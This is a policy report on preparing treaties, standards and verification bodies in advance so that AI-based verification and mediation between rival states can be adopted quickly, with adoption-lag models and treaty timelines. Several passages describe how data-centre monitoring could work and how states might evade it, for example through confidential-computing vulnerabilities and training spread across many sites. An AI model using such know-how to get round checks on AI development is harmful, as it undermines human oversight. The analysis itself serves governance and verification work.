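# Preparing institutions and standby agreements so that AI for verification and mediation can be adopted quickly

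## What it means to prepare agreements and institutions in advance

Governments and companies sometimes settle the terms of an agreement before they need it. They draft the text, pass the supporting law, agree on equipment or staff an office, and then keep the result ready. This report calls this pre-building, which means preparing texts, powers, standards or bodies before the tool or the political decision that will use them exists. Researchers and AI developers now propose it for AI systems that rivals could use to check on each other or settle their disputes.

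Suppose engineers in one country have built a device that shows whether a data centre in a rival country is training a new AI model or merely running a finished one, and it works in the laboratory. No treaty names the device, no inspector has the right to carry it into the rival's building, and neither side has approved the hardware. The host (the side whose site the device would monitor) wants proof that it cannot leak secrets, and the inspecting party (the side that relies on the result) wants proof that nobody has tampered with it. Even if both governments decided tomorrow that they wanted a deal, they would be unable to use the device for some time.

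The case is invented, but it closely resembles real projects. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a testbed that the startup Lucid Computing operates on H100 servers. At Lucid, a government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes both failures and successes. The paper includes no test results from either project.

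### Three kinds of coordinating AI

Coordinating AI is AI that several parties use together to verify, monitor, mediate or arbitrate an agreement between them. There are roughly three kinds of proposals, and they are at quite different stages.

Verification of AI development is the furthest along. It would let a company or a state prove a narrow claim about what its computers are doing. Amodo's examples are that a cluster of chips only runs models and trains none, that the model in service is the one that passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Much of the equipment is ordinary hardware, such as taps that record network traffic. AI is what is being inspected and, in some proposals, also does the inspecting. Components and pilots exist, but complete systems for use between rival states are still only designs. One such design, *There is no need for mutually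 trusted chips*, is a working draft that leaves data centres unknown to the verifier out of scope. Human inspectors could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. The most demanding grade of AI audit would involve short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues, quoted in the same taxonomy, call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

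*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a proposed confidential AI auditor might work. Two organisations jointly engage an AI system and agree on the questions it must answer. The system examines all of one side's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Both sides then receive its conclusions, with a statement of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it, and the operator deletes the data. The appeal is that a rival learns only the answer. Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability, and it suggests financial audits and supply-chain checks as possible early uses.

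AI mediators and arbitrators exist only in simple forms. In Forethought's design for a mediator, each party briefs an AI delegate, and a neutral system hears private information from both sides and searches for a deal that both would accept. An arbitrator would rule on disputes under a contract clause that names it, and the parties could appeal to humans. Language models can already do the arbitrator's work at a basic level. They can read a contract, collect documents, weigh the arguments and explain a ruling. Forethought accepts that today's systems cannot be made secure enough for high-stakes negotiation, or fully and verifiably neutral. Better engineering will not remove every obstacle, because impossibility theorems imply that a party will sometimes do best by misrepresenting its position to the mediator, unless the designers give up many deals that would have been good for everyone.

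### One actor against all parties

One willing actor can put AI to harmful use, but a coordinated use such as verification works only if every necessary party accepts it, including the side being inspected.

Even when each state is likely to cooperate, it can be likely that at least one will misuse AI and unlikely that all will agree to adopt a verification tool. Suppose that ten states could each do something dangerous with AI, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of doing it in a given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the same ten states must all adopt a verification tool, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

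The independence assumption understates the chance of agreement, because governments watch one another and one state's consent makes the next state's consent easier. The number of necessary parties may also be much smaller than ten. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Even if the two decide independently, a 90 per cent chance that each agrees gives an 81 per cent chance that both do, much higher than for ten parties.

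But small numbers also make adoption easier for groups with harmful aims. Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could help price-fixers or people planning a coup, and that small cliques with clear interests often find it easier to act together. A cartel of three firms needs only three adopters, so it could well be using an AI mediator while diplomats are still discussing whether to allow one.

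Two further terms put the asymmetry into units of time. The adoption lag is the time from a tool working to all the necessary parties using it. The adoption gap is the amount by which that lag exceeds the time one actor needs to put dangerous AI to use. If party *i* needs a time *aᵢ* to take up the tool, and willing actor *j* needs a time *mⱼ* to do harm, then

$$\text{adoption gap} = \max_i a_i - \min_j m_j$$

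The lag is the time the slowest necessary party takes to adopt a tool, and the gap is how much longer that is than the time the fastest willing actor needs to put a dangerous system to use. If the parties' times don't depend on one another, adding a necessary party can lengthen the lag but not shorten it. Adding a willing actor can likewise widen the gap but not narrow it. In a hypothetical case, if governments need 30 months to bring a working verifier into service and a reckless developer needs six months to put a dangerous system to use, the gap is 24 months, and preparation that saved the governments a year would halve it.

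### Preparing a tool and preparing its adoption

If a tool first works at date *T* and the adoption lag is *L*, joint use begins at *T* + *L*. Engineers and their funders can bring *T* forward, while preparing agreements and institutions in advance shortens *L*. The two efforts need different people, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes two ways to speed up helpful AI. The first is to develop the tool itself sooner, through better training data, better software around the model and a larger share of computing power. The second is to remove barriers to adoption by building usable interfaces, earning a reputation for trustworthiness, supplying privacy systems for cautious users, and making sure that key institutions are ready to adopt important applications quickly. The purpose of removing these barriers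 is to have a tool in use as soon as the underlying capability exists. Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could matter a great deal while AI is advancing fast, because protection against a risky capability could then arrive before the capability instead of after it.

Forethought adds that people can often accelerate a helpful application on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require consensus. This is only partly true of AI used for coordination. A government can draft a treaty, amend its own law and pay for equipment tests without anyone's permission, but it cannot approve a monitoring device on its rival's behalf, and waiting for that approval is part of the delay in adoption.

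Forethought would largely leave the adoption of many tools to the market, since firms have commercial reasons to buy cheaper negotiation and arbitration. Its 2026 sketches name exceptions. Diplomacy will probably adopt these tools more slowly than business. Confidential monitoring may need large upfront investments while its benefits are spread across society, so commercial incentives alone are unlikely to be enough. Verification between rival states involves both diplomacy and confidential monitoring. Forethought also expects that users will want to build confidence in an AI arbitrator before they bind themselves to it for meaningful stakes, and that courts will need to recognise its decisions. Both steps may take a long time, which is a reason to start early. These are informed judgements, as Forethought does not measure how long any institution took to adopt anything.

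Amodo's engineers write that some verification tools are general while others fit a single claim, and that they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most. A draft agreement would identify those claims, so work on *L* can also bring *T* forward.

### What can be prepared

Four things lend themselves to work in advance.

- Agreement texts. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A full draft, led by the United States, was ready years before governments came round to it, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recount.
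- Legal powers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Yet no American federal law obliges developers to report such incidents to their own government, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian daily, points out. A reporting duty would give officials something to send.
- Technical standards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world, which would capture traffic for later checking. A standard could settle beforehand what such a device may record and which tests it must pass.
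- Standing bodies. Several governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and already work together in an international network. Chatham House, the London policy institute that published the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, recommends giving them a formal role in crisis response alongside their research.

The Kigali draft saved time once governments were willing to act, but it had no visible effect on their willingness. Chatham House, which wants ready-made treaties to have a fixed core and adaptable parts, also says that the use of a prepared text in a crisis still depends on political will at that moment.

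For AI, the closest thing to such a text is an outline. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review recent treaty proposals and recommend one of their own. Their summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, describes a threshold of computing power above which AI development would require audits. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten want measures that governments could implement immediately, within a structure flexible enough to incorporate later research.

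### Why prepare before anyone has decided

Chatham House thinks that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, and that crises tend to put existing mechanisms to work rather than create new ones. It studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that attempts to build technical expertise, institutions and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail.

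Three cases are weak support for such a general claim, and one of the paper's own examples is evidence against it. Washington and Moscow set up their emergency hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, without a standing arrangement to activate. But the hotline needed only two parties and a communications link. An inspection system for data centres also needs approved hardware and legal access, so the argument for preparing it early is much stronger.

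AI developers' own employees made the most prominent request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of 28 July. It warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. Its signatories say that society may need the option to buy time, that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for pacing the whole field do not exist. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those technical and governance tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do not want a pause; he said the companies are looking for the option of one, with support from a third party when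 the time comes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this one-actor problem in terms of game theory. Many of the people building AI think that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

The letter won a wide range of signatures because it separated preparing from deciding. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. But according to a count that thezvi reproduces, only about 4 per cent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, from 9.8 per cent at Anthropic down to 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind.

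Critics disagree about the drawbacks of the separation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, calls the letter soft-pedalling. He writes that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once. On that view, building an option for later understates the danger. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but defends the request on the grounds that if intervention becomes necessary, there will be no time left to prepare for it.

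Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, tells Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the US and Chinese presidents to make a direct deal after a deadly AI incident, and says the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence does not exist today. If he is right, a finished treaty text would be less useful than approved verification equipment and the legal power to use it.

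The US government may also decline to lead. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump has taken a strong stance against pacing frontier AI development and against binding AI regulation. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the laboratories to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Companies can design equipment and test methods this way, but they cannot give an inspector the right to enter a building in another country.

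## How long adoption takes, and which steps can be done early

After a verification tool first works, several steps remain before rival governments can use it together. Negotiators have to agree on a text, and enough governments have to ratify it to bring it into force. Inspectors have to be hired and trained, and engineers on both sides have to approve the equipment before it is installed. The time these steps take is the adoption lag, and most of them can begin before the tool is finished.

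Each job has its own slowest party, so the total can be longer than any one government would have needed alone.

### Which steps must wait for the tool

Negotiators can settle much of an agreement's text without a working verification device. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists choices that governments would face in a deal on AI computing: whether to limit training, use or both; how long after an activity a check may take place; where to put the machines that run the checks; and whether to exempt older chips. These choices are mostly political, and governments could start debating them now.

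Numerical limits are harder to set early. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect sensors placed outside the chips, such as power meters, to have significant margins of error. If negotiators limit undeclared computing before anyone has measured those margins, they may choose a figure that inspectors can't check. They could still agree on the rule and leave the figure blank until the sensors have been tested.

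A more serious objection is that states may refuse to bargain until they know how they would detect cheating. Harack and colleagues point to the last years of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. If AI follows that pattern, serious bargaining will begin only when the tool is available, and drafting an agreement early will save little more than the drafting time. The objection is weaker for methods that already work, such as sending inspectors to count chips.

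Entry into force doesn't legally depend on the tool either. Domestic ratification takes up most of this step, and a legislature can approve an agreement before the tool is finished, though some legislators will want to see the tool first.

A verification body can recruit inspectors and teach them to count chips, read records and interview staff before anyone has built a new device. Only training on the device itself has to wait. The time needed also depends on who employs the inspectors. Baker and colleagues think setting up a neutral third party may take longer than arranging for two governments to check each other. They suggest a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

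Only part of equipment approval can be done before the tool is ready. The parties can agree on tests and examine components such as seals and enclosures, but they cannot approve a final design until it exists.

Installation has to wait for the approved device and the host's permission to enter, but some preparation can be done earlier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say governments should start tracking AI chips closely now, because technicians must be able to locate a chip before they can fit a device to it. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections raise fewer security concerns.

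### Adding up the steps

If nobody has prepared anything and the jobs follow one another, joint use of a tool that first works at date *T* begins at

$$U_{\text{unprepared}} = T + n + f + s + e + i$$

where *n* is the time for negotiation, *f* for entry into force, *s* for staffing the body, *e* for approving the equipment and *i* for installing it. If the parties complete their preparations at date *P*, joint use begins at

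$$U_{\text{prepared}} = \max(T, P) + a + r + i$$

where *a* is the time to activate the standby agreement and *r* is the approval work that remains once the final design exists. Joint use needs both the tool and the preparations, so the later of the two dates counts.

This example uses invented durations to illustrate how much time preparation could save. Without preparation, governments spend 24 months on negotiation, 12 on entry into force, 12 on staffing, 18 on equipment approval and 6 on installation, a total of 72 months after the tool works. If they have finished preparing by the time the tool works, they need 2 months for activation, 4 for the remaining approval and 6 for installation, a total of 12 months, which may still be longer than a single actor needs to misuse AI.

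The 60-month difference somewhat overstates the time preparation saves, because even unprepared governments would do some jobs in parallel. If they staffed the body and approved the equipment while waiting for ratifications, the three steps would take 18 months in total, rather than the 42 months they take in sequence (12, 12 and 18). The unprepared total would fall to 48 months, and preparation would save 36 months.

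Preparation also takes time. In the example, governments have to do 62 months of work before date *P*, consisting of negotiation, entry into force, staffing and 14 of the 18 months of equipment approval. If the tool is 36 months away and they start today, doing one job after another, they finish in month 62, which is 26 months after the tool works, and joint use begins in month 74. If they wait for the tool before starting, joint use begins in month 108.

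They save 34 months, their 36-month head start minus the 2 months for activation. Doing jobs in parallel, as before, would bring both dates forward by 24 months, so the saving would be the same. Governments that can't finish in time therefore still gain about a month for every month they start early.

### How long four treaties took

A treaty's depositary, the government or official that keeps the original text, records when states sign the treaty and when it enters into force, but not when a body hired its staff or when engineers approved a camera. The measured durations therefore cover fewer steps than the model does. The table also gives the time from entry into force to first use, meaning the first inspections, observation flights or limits on production. All durations are approximate.

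| Treaty | Negotiation | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to first use | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years (1980 to 1992) | 51 months (January 1993 to April 1997) | 1 month (first inspections, June 1997) | Negotiation |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 25 months (February 1990 to March 1992) | 117 months (March 1992 to January 2002) | 7 months (first regular flights, August 2002) | Entry into force |
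| New START | 11 months (May 2009 to April 2010) | 10 months (April 2010 to February 2011) | 2 months (first inspections, April 2011) | Negotiation, narrowly |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months (December 1986 to September 1987) | 15 months (September 1987 to January 1989) | 6 months (first limits on CFCs, July 1989) | Entry into force |

The start date of a negotiation is partly a judgment call. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 but received a mandate to negotiate a full convention only in 1984. Counting from 1984 would give eight years of negotiation instead of 12, and negotiation would still be the longest step.

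In all four cases, the parties spent most of the time reaching agreement and bringing it into force, and first use followed within seven months. This is encouraging for preparation, because negotiation and ratification are also the steps that depend least on a finished tool. Staffing and equipment may still have taken longer than the short final step suggests, since that work can overlap with ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force no sooner than two years after the signing ceremony, and not until 180 days after the 65th ratification. Officials used the wait to recruit and train inspectors, who were ready when the convention took effect.

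The Open Skies treaty, which lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, shows that a finished text can achieve little by itself. Negotiations took 25 months, but the treaty then took almost ten years to enter into force, chiefly because it needed ratification by Russia and Belarus, which came only in 2001. In the model's terms, date *P* did not arrive when the text was finished. The illustrative example allows 12 months for entry into force. Replacing that with the 117 months Open Skies took would raise the unprepared total from 72 months to 177.

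The fast cases may have been the easy ones. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had only two parties, and their inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for about 15 years under the treaty it replaced. The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals, and governments had already agreed on a framework convention for the ozone layer in 1985. Its 15-month wait to take effect was partly a choice, because the negotiators had set 1 January 1989 as the earliest starting date. An AI agreement between rivals would have no earlier inspection system to copy and would govern a technology that changes much faster than refrigerants do.

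The table also leaves out treaties that have not entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. Since all four treaties in the table did enter into force, a planner who treated their average as typical would probably be too optimistic.

### When the tools could be ready

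There is no single value of *T* to use in the model, because some verification methods are close to usable and others are years away. The most detailed estimates come from a study that Scher and Thiergart wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Method | Estimated time to design and implement |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared data centres | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
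| Sensors that record power draw or network traffic | 1 to 3 years |
| A secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure fitted to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New AI chips with stronger built-in security | 2 to 5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust to re-run each other's work | 1 to 6 years |

These figures rest on assumptions that Scher and Thiergart call very optimistic. They suppose political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide, and thousands of people available to do the work. They made the estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them. On the other hand, they assume the checks must withstand a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade them.

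Their figures already include implementation, so adding the example's full 72 months would count some steps twice. An estimate of one to three years for a retrofitted device covers developing, producing and fitting it. It assumes strong political will, so it leaves out the years governments may spend reaching an agreement.

The range is widest for the trusted data centre because of a trade-off between technology and access. Such a centre would repeat part of a declared computation and report only whether it matches the declaration. Its users would have to believe that none of its many hardware suppliers had planted a hidden weakness, and proving that could take years of joint engineering. Alternatively, the parties could keep the staff on site with little outside contact and restrict the information that leaves the building, which would need less new technology but more political will. The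 date *T* therefore depends partly on how much intrusion governments will accept.

Scher and Thiergart see a similar trade-off in a method that needs no new AI chips and no access to secret code. Technicians would group chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still answer users' text queries, but it would exchange data with other pods too slowly to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors and cameras would confirm that nobody had changed the wiring. The method could be among the most effective if governments needed verification soon, but the slow connections might also block legitimate work with images or video, and new training techniques could make them less effective at limiting training.

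Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about equipment outside the chips, which they think engineers might design, build and deploy in as little as several months of focused effort. They expect new mechanisms inside the chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. They deliberately make pessimistic technical assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. Their political assumption is that key states take the problem seriously. Otherwise, they expect AI computations to stay largely unverifiable.

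The estimate of several months may well be right for a simple device at a few sites, but it is hard to see how it could hold for every large data centre in two rival countries. Harack and colleagues also say that their own scheme for recording data-centre traffic leaves open many questions about the difficulty, cost and time of deploying it at scale.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and sorted verification methods by readiness, but did not estimate how long each would take to adopt. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work could start at short notice, although nobody knows how reliably they would catch a state determined to cheat. Methods based on chips or attached devices will probably remain open to circumvention until researchers solve a number of problems, several of which had received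 little or no work by early 2025.

Scher and Thiergart's account of production suggests that installation could take longer than the six months allowed in the illustrative example. They estimate that it would take about a year to mass-produce and retrofit a secure processor, and many months to a couple of years to mass-produce sensors. Precise monitoring may need one device for every data-centre AI chip, which means making and fitting millions of them. Using one device per server rack would be quicker but less accurate. If installation took 24 months, the example's total time with preparation would rise from 12 months to 30.

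Governments could shorten this step by manufacturing devices before they activate the agreement. But Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots first, then having first-rate experts try to defeat the equipment, and only then manufacturing it. A government that stockpiles devices before those attacks may end up with a million that share a flaw. A flaw inside the AI chips themselves would be even more expensive to fix. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $120 billion.

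Work published in 2026 has done more to confirm the shortest estimates than to change the longest ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, which is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's figure of under a year. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that a first version of verification could run on existing technology. It would rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets an agreed program examine private data and release only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this, and he thinks others could apply their approach at scale today.

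He limits the claim to commercial models and other work of low or medium sensitivity, because confidential computing was not designed to withstand an attack by a great power. Baker and colleagues also give reason for caution, citing an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology and the security hardware beneath it.

Harack still expects a complete and robust system to take "a few years", the same estimate he and his colleagues gave a year earlier, in 2025. It is not very surprising that the estimate hasn't shortened, since it always assumed years of serious effort, and there had been little such effort when the researchers first made it. Baker and colleagues cited $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.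 Until governments or companies fund work on a much larger scale, the date *T* for the stronger methods will probably keep moving further into the future.

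## Agreement texts that leave room for later tools

The stronger verification tools are still years away, so any agreement governments negotiate now has to leave room for equipment that nobody has built. Treaty drafters usually do this by splitting the agreement into layers. The main text states the obligation and how certain the parties need to be that everyone is meeting it. A technical annex contains the methods, equipment and numbers, including a list of the tools inspectors may use. The main text also gives some body the power to change the annex and sets the procedure for doing so.

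The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it doesn't list the inspectors' tools. The agency's standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, sets the goal of timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but doesn't define the quantity. The agency chose the figures itself (8 kilograms for plutonium) and has kept adding equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a current total of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

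In the 1990s the agency's inspectors also began wiping surfaces at nuclear sites to look for traces of undeclared work. They needed no new treaty to do this where they already had a right to enter. To get into more places, the agency had to draw up an additional protocol in 1997, and each state decides separately whether to accept it. An annex can therefore add a new tool fairly easily if inspectors will use it on places and information that the host has already opened to them, but if the tool needs wider access, the parties have to renegotiate. An AI auditor that reads training code needs far more access than a power meter does, even if inspectors use both to answer the same question.

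Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that in domestic law, rules written for one technology become brittle, while general rules about fraud or harm keep working. He would leave most new technology to existing law and to judges. Rival states can't do this because they rarely accept a common court. But he warns of "ossification", where updating a rule becomes so laborious that regulators stop trying. The same could happen to an annex if changing it is nearly as hard as changing the treaty.

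### Three ways to change an annex

Under an ordinary amendment procedure, governments adopt a new text and each then ratifies it at home. The change binds only the states that ratify. This procedure failed for the 1960 safety convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. An amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect.

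The convention that replaced it in 1974 introduced tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. A change to most of the technical annex takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If fewer object, the change applies to every party except those that objected. The procedure normally takes at least 18 months, with a year for objections and six months before the change applies.

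The third way is binding adjustment, and the Montreal Protocol has the best-known version. Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten the limits and timetables for chemicals already on the protocol's lists, and revise the figures for how much each one damages ozone, without ratification. The text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) requires a proposal to reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties first try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party six months after the UN circulates it, including those that voted against it.

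In practice an adjustment takes a little over a year from proposal to effect. The parties adopted adjustments at a meeting in Vienna that ended on 7 December 1995. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), these would take effect for most of the lists on 5 August 1996, eight months after adoption and at least 14 months after they were proposed. In September 1997 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at a single meeting. Under the United Nations notice, the adjustments would take effect after six months, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications and came into force only in November 1999, 26 months after adoption.

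Delays like these would do more harm in an agreement on AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If an agreement caps the computation in a training run and that trend continues, then after *m* months developers can get as much capability out of a permitted run as they could once have got from a run larger by a factor of

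$$3^{m/12}$$

| Procedure | Whom the change binds | Time from adoption to effect | How much looser the cap becomes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment (Montreal Protocol, 1997) | States that ratify | 26 months | 11 times |
| Tacit acceptance (IMO) | All parties except objectors | 18 months or more | 5 times or more |
| Binding adjustment (Montreal Protocol, 1995) | All parties | 8 months | 2 times |

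The last column assumes that research on training methods continues at its usual pace. An agreement that also restricted that research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would weaken more slowly.

Binding adjustment is the fastest of the three but the hardest for governments to accept, because a state agrees in advance to obey limits it may vote against. The Montreal Protocol made this easier to accept by restricting adjustments to chemicals that every party had already agreed to control, and by letting a majority of developing countries block any change.

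### Did a ready draft make Kigali fast?

The first of those features is why hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) needed a full amendment. Companies had developed these refrigerants to replace ones that destroyed ozone. HFCs do little damage to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. They were on none of the protocol's lists, so the parties had no HFC limits to adjust. Under Article 2(10), in the text UNEP publishes, adding a substance requires the slower amendment procedure of the parent convention.

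Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an HFC amendment in the spring of 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed another later that year. India, China and several Gulf states resisted, arguing in part that HFCs were a matter for the climate treaties. China softened its position in 2013 after Presidents Obama and Xi met, and India submitted its own proposal in 2015. In November 2015 the parties agreed in Dubai to work towards an amendment within a year, and they adopted it in Kigali on 15 October 2016. It came into force at the start of 2019.

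More than seven years passed between the first proposal and adoption, so Chatham House's view that the ready US-led draft made agreement faster is hard to accept for the process as a whole. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026), a paper on the politics of cooling chemicals, gives the length of the negotiations as eight years.

The claim is more plausible for the final stretch, from Dubai to Kigali, which took 11 months. Yet governments had negotiated the original protocol in about nine months without a finished draft to start from. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nearly 200 parties had to agree in Kigali, while about two dozen governments signed in 1987. But the negotiators in 2016 didn't have a single ready text either. A document that UNEP prepared for the Kigali meeting merges four rival amendment proposals and refers to further elements that parties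 had proposed at a special meeting that year. The drafts had probably helped by showing where governments disagreed, but the parties still had to settle the dates and baselines for developing countries in the last months.

Kigali's negotiators could also draw on nearly three decades of experience with phase-downs under an existing protocol, which had a fund to help poorer countries switch chemicals and trade penalties for states that broke the rules. Some large chemical companies expected to profit from the next generation of refrigerants. An AI agreement would start without most of these advantages, so a ready draft would probably save less time than it did in Kigali.

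Although the United States had written a draft of the Kigali Amendment, the Senate did not approve the amendment until 2022, six years after its adoption. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* forecasts that the Environmental Protection Agency will propose rules in 2026 that could delay parts of the phase-down by up to a decade. By April 2026, 163 countries and the European Union had ratified.

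The amendment did make later changes easier. According to the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, it widened Article 2(9) so that parties can adjust the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate. The parties had to ratify once to bring in the new subject, and can now update those figures by the fast procedure. An AI agreement could cover a kind of system or chip that its drafters hadn't foreseen in the same way.

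Chatham House sets three conditions for a ready-made agreement to work after a crisis:

- States must fix its core beforehand, including its scope, main obligations and wording, how they will carry it out and, in general terms, how they will handle compliance.
- They must be able to adapt it later, through an amendment procedure for instance, and to choose the parts that fit the crisis.
- Those who implement it must be ready to use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, with or without new ones.

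Kigali met the third condition easily and the first only near the end. For AI, the third looks hardest to meet, since no international body enforces rules on data centres. Chatham House also suggests that drafters can put off difficult questions about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments come to approve the text. This fits badly with its first condition. If those questions are what kept governments from agreeing, a draft that leaves them out may save little time.

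### An annex that holds up the treaty

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 and left one annex for later. The annex covers Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, a system under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) reports that governments set this sensitive question aside so they could conclude the agreement.

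Member states were meant to finish the annex to the WHO pandemic agreement by May 2026. They missed that deadline and gave themselves another year, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more sessions, in January, February and March. Eighteen months after its adoption, the agreement does not yet bind any state, because states cannot sign it until the annex is finished, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

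The annex is difficult because it sets out what each side must give. Under the planned system, participating drug makers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). Developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts, and nearly every regional bloc demanded this when the eighth round opened (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). That same month, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, 2026).

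Even the parts that sound technical have political consequences. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes negotiators still working in September on which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and whom an advisory group should report to. Each choice affects who controls the samples. Some delegations told Ramakrishnan they saw no reason to rush with so much at stake.

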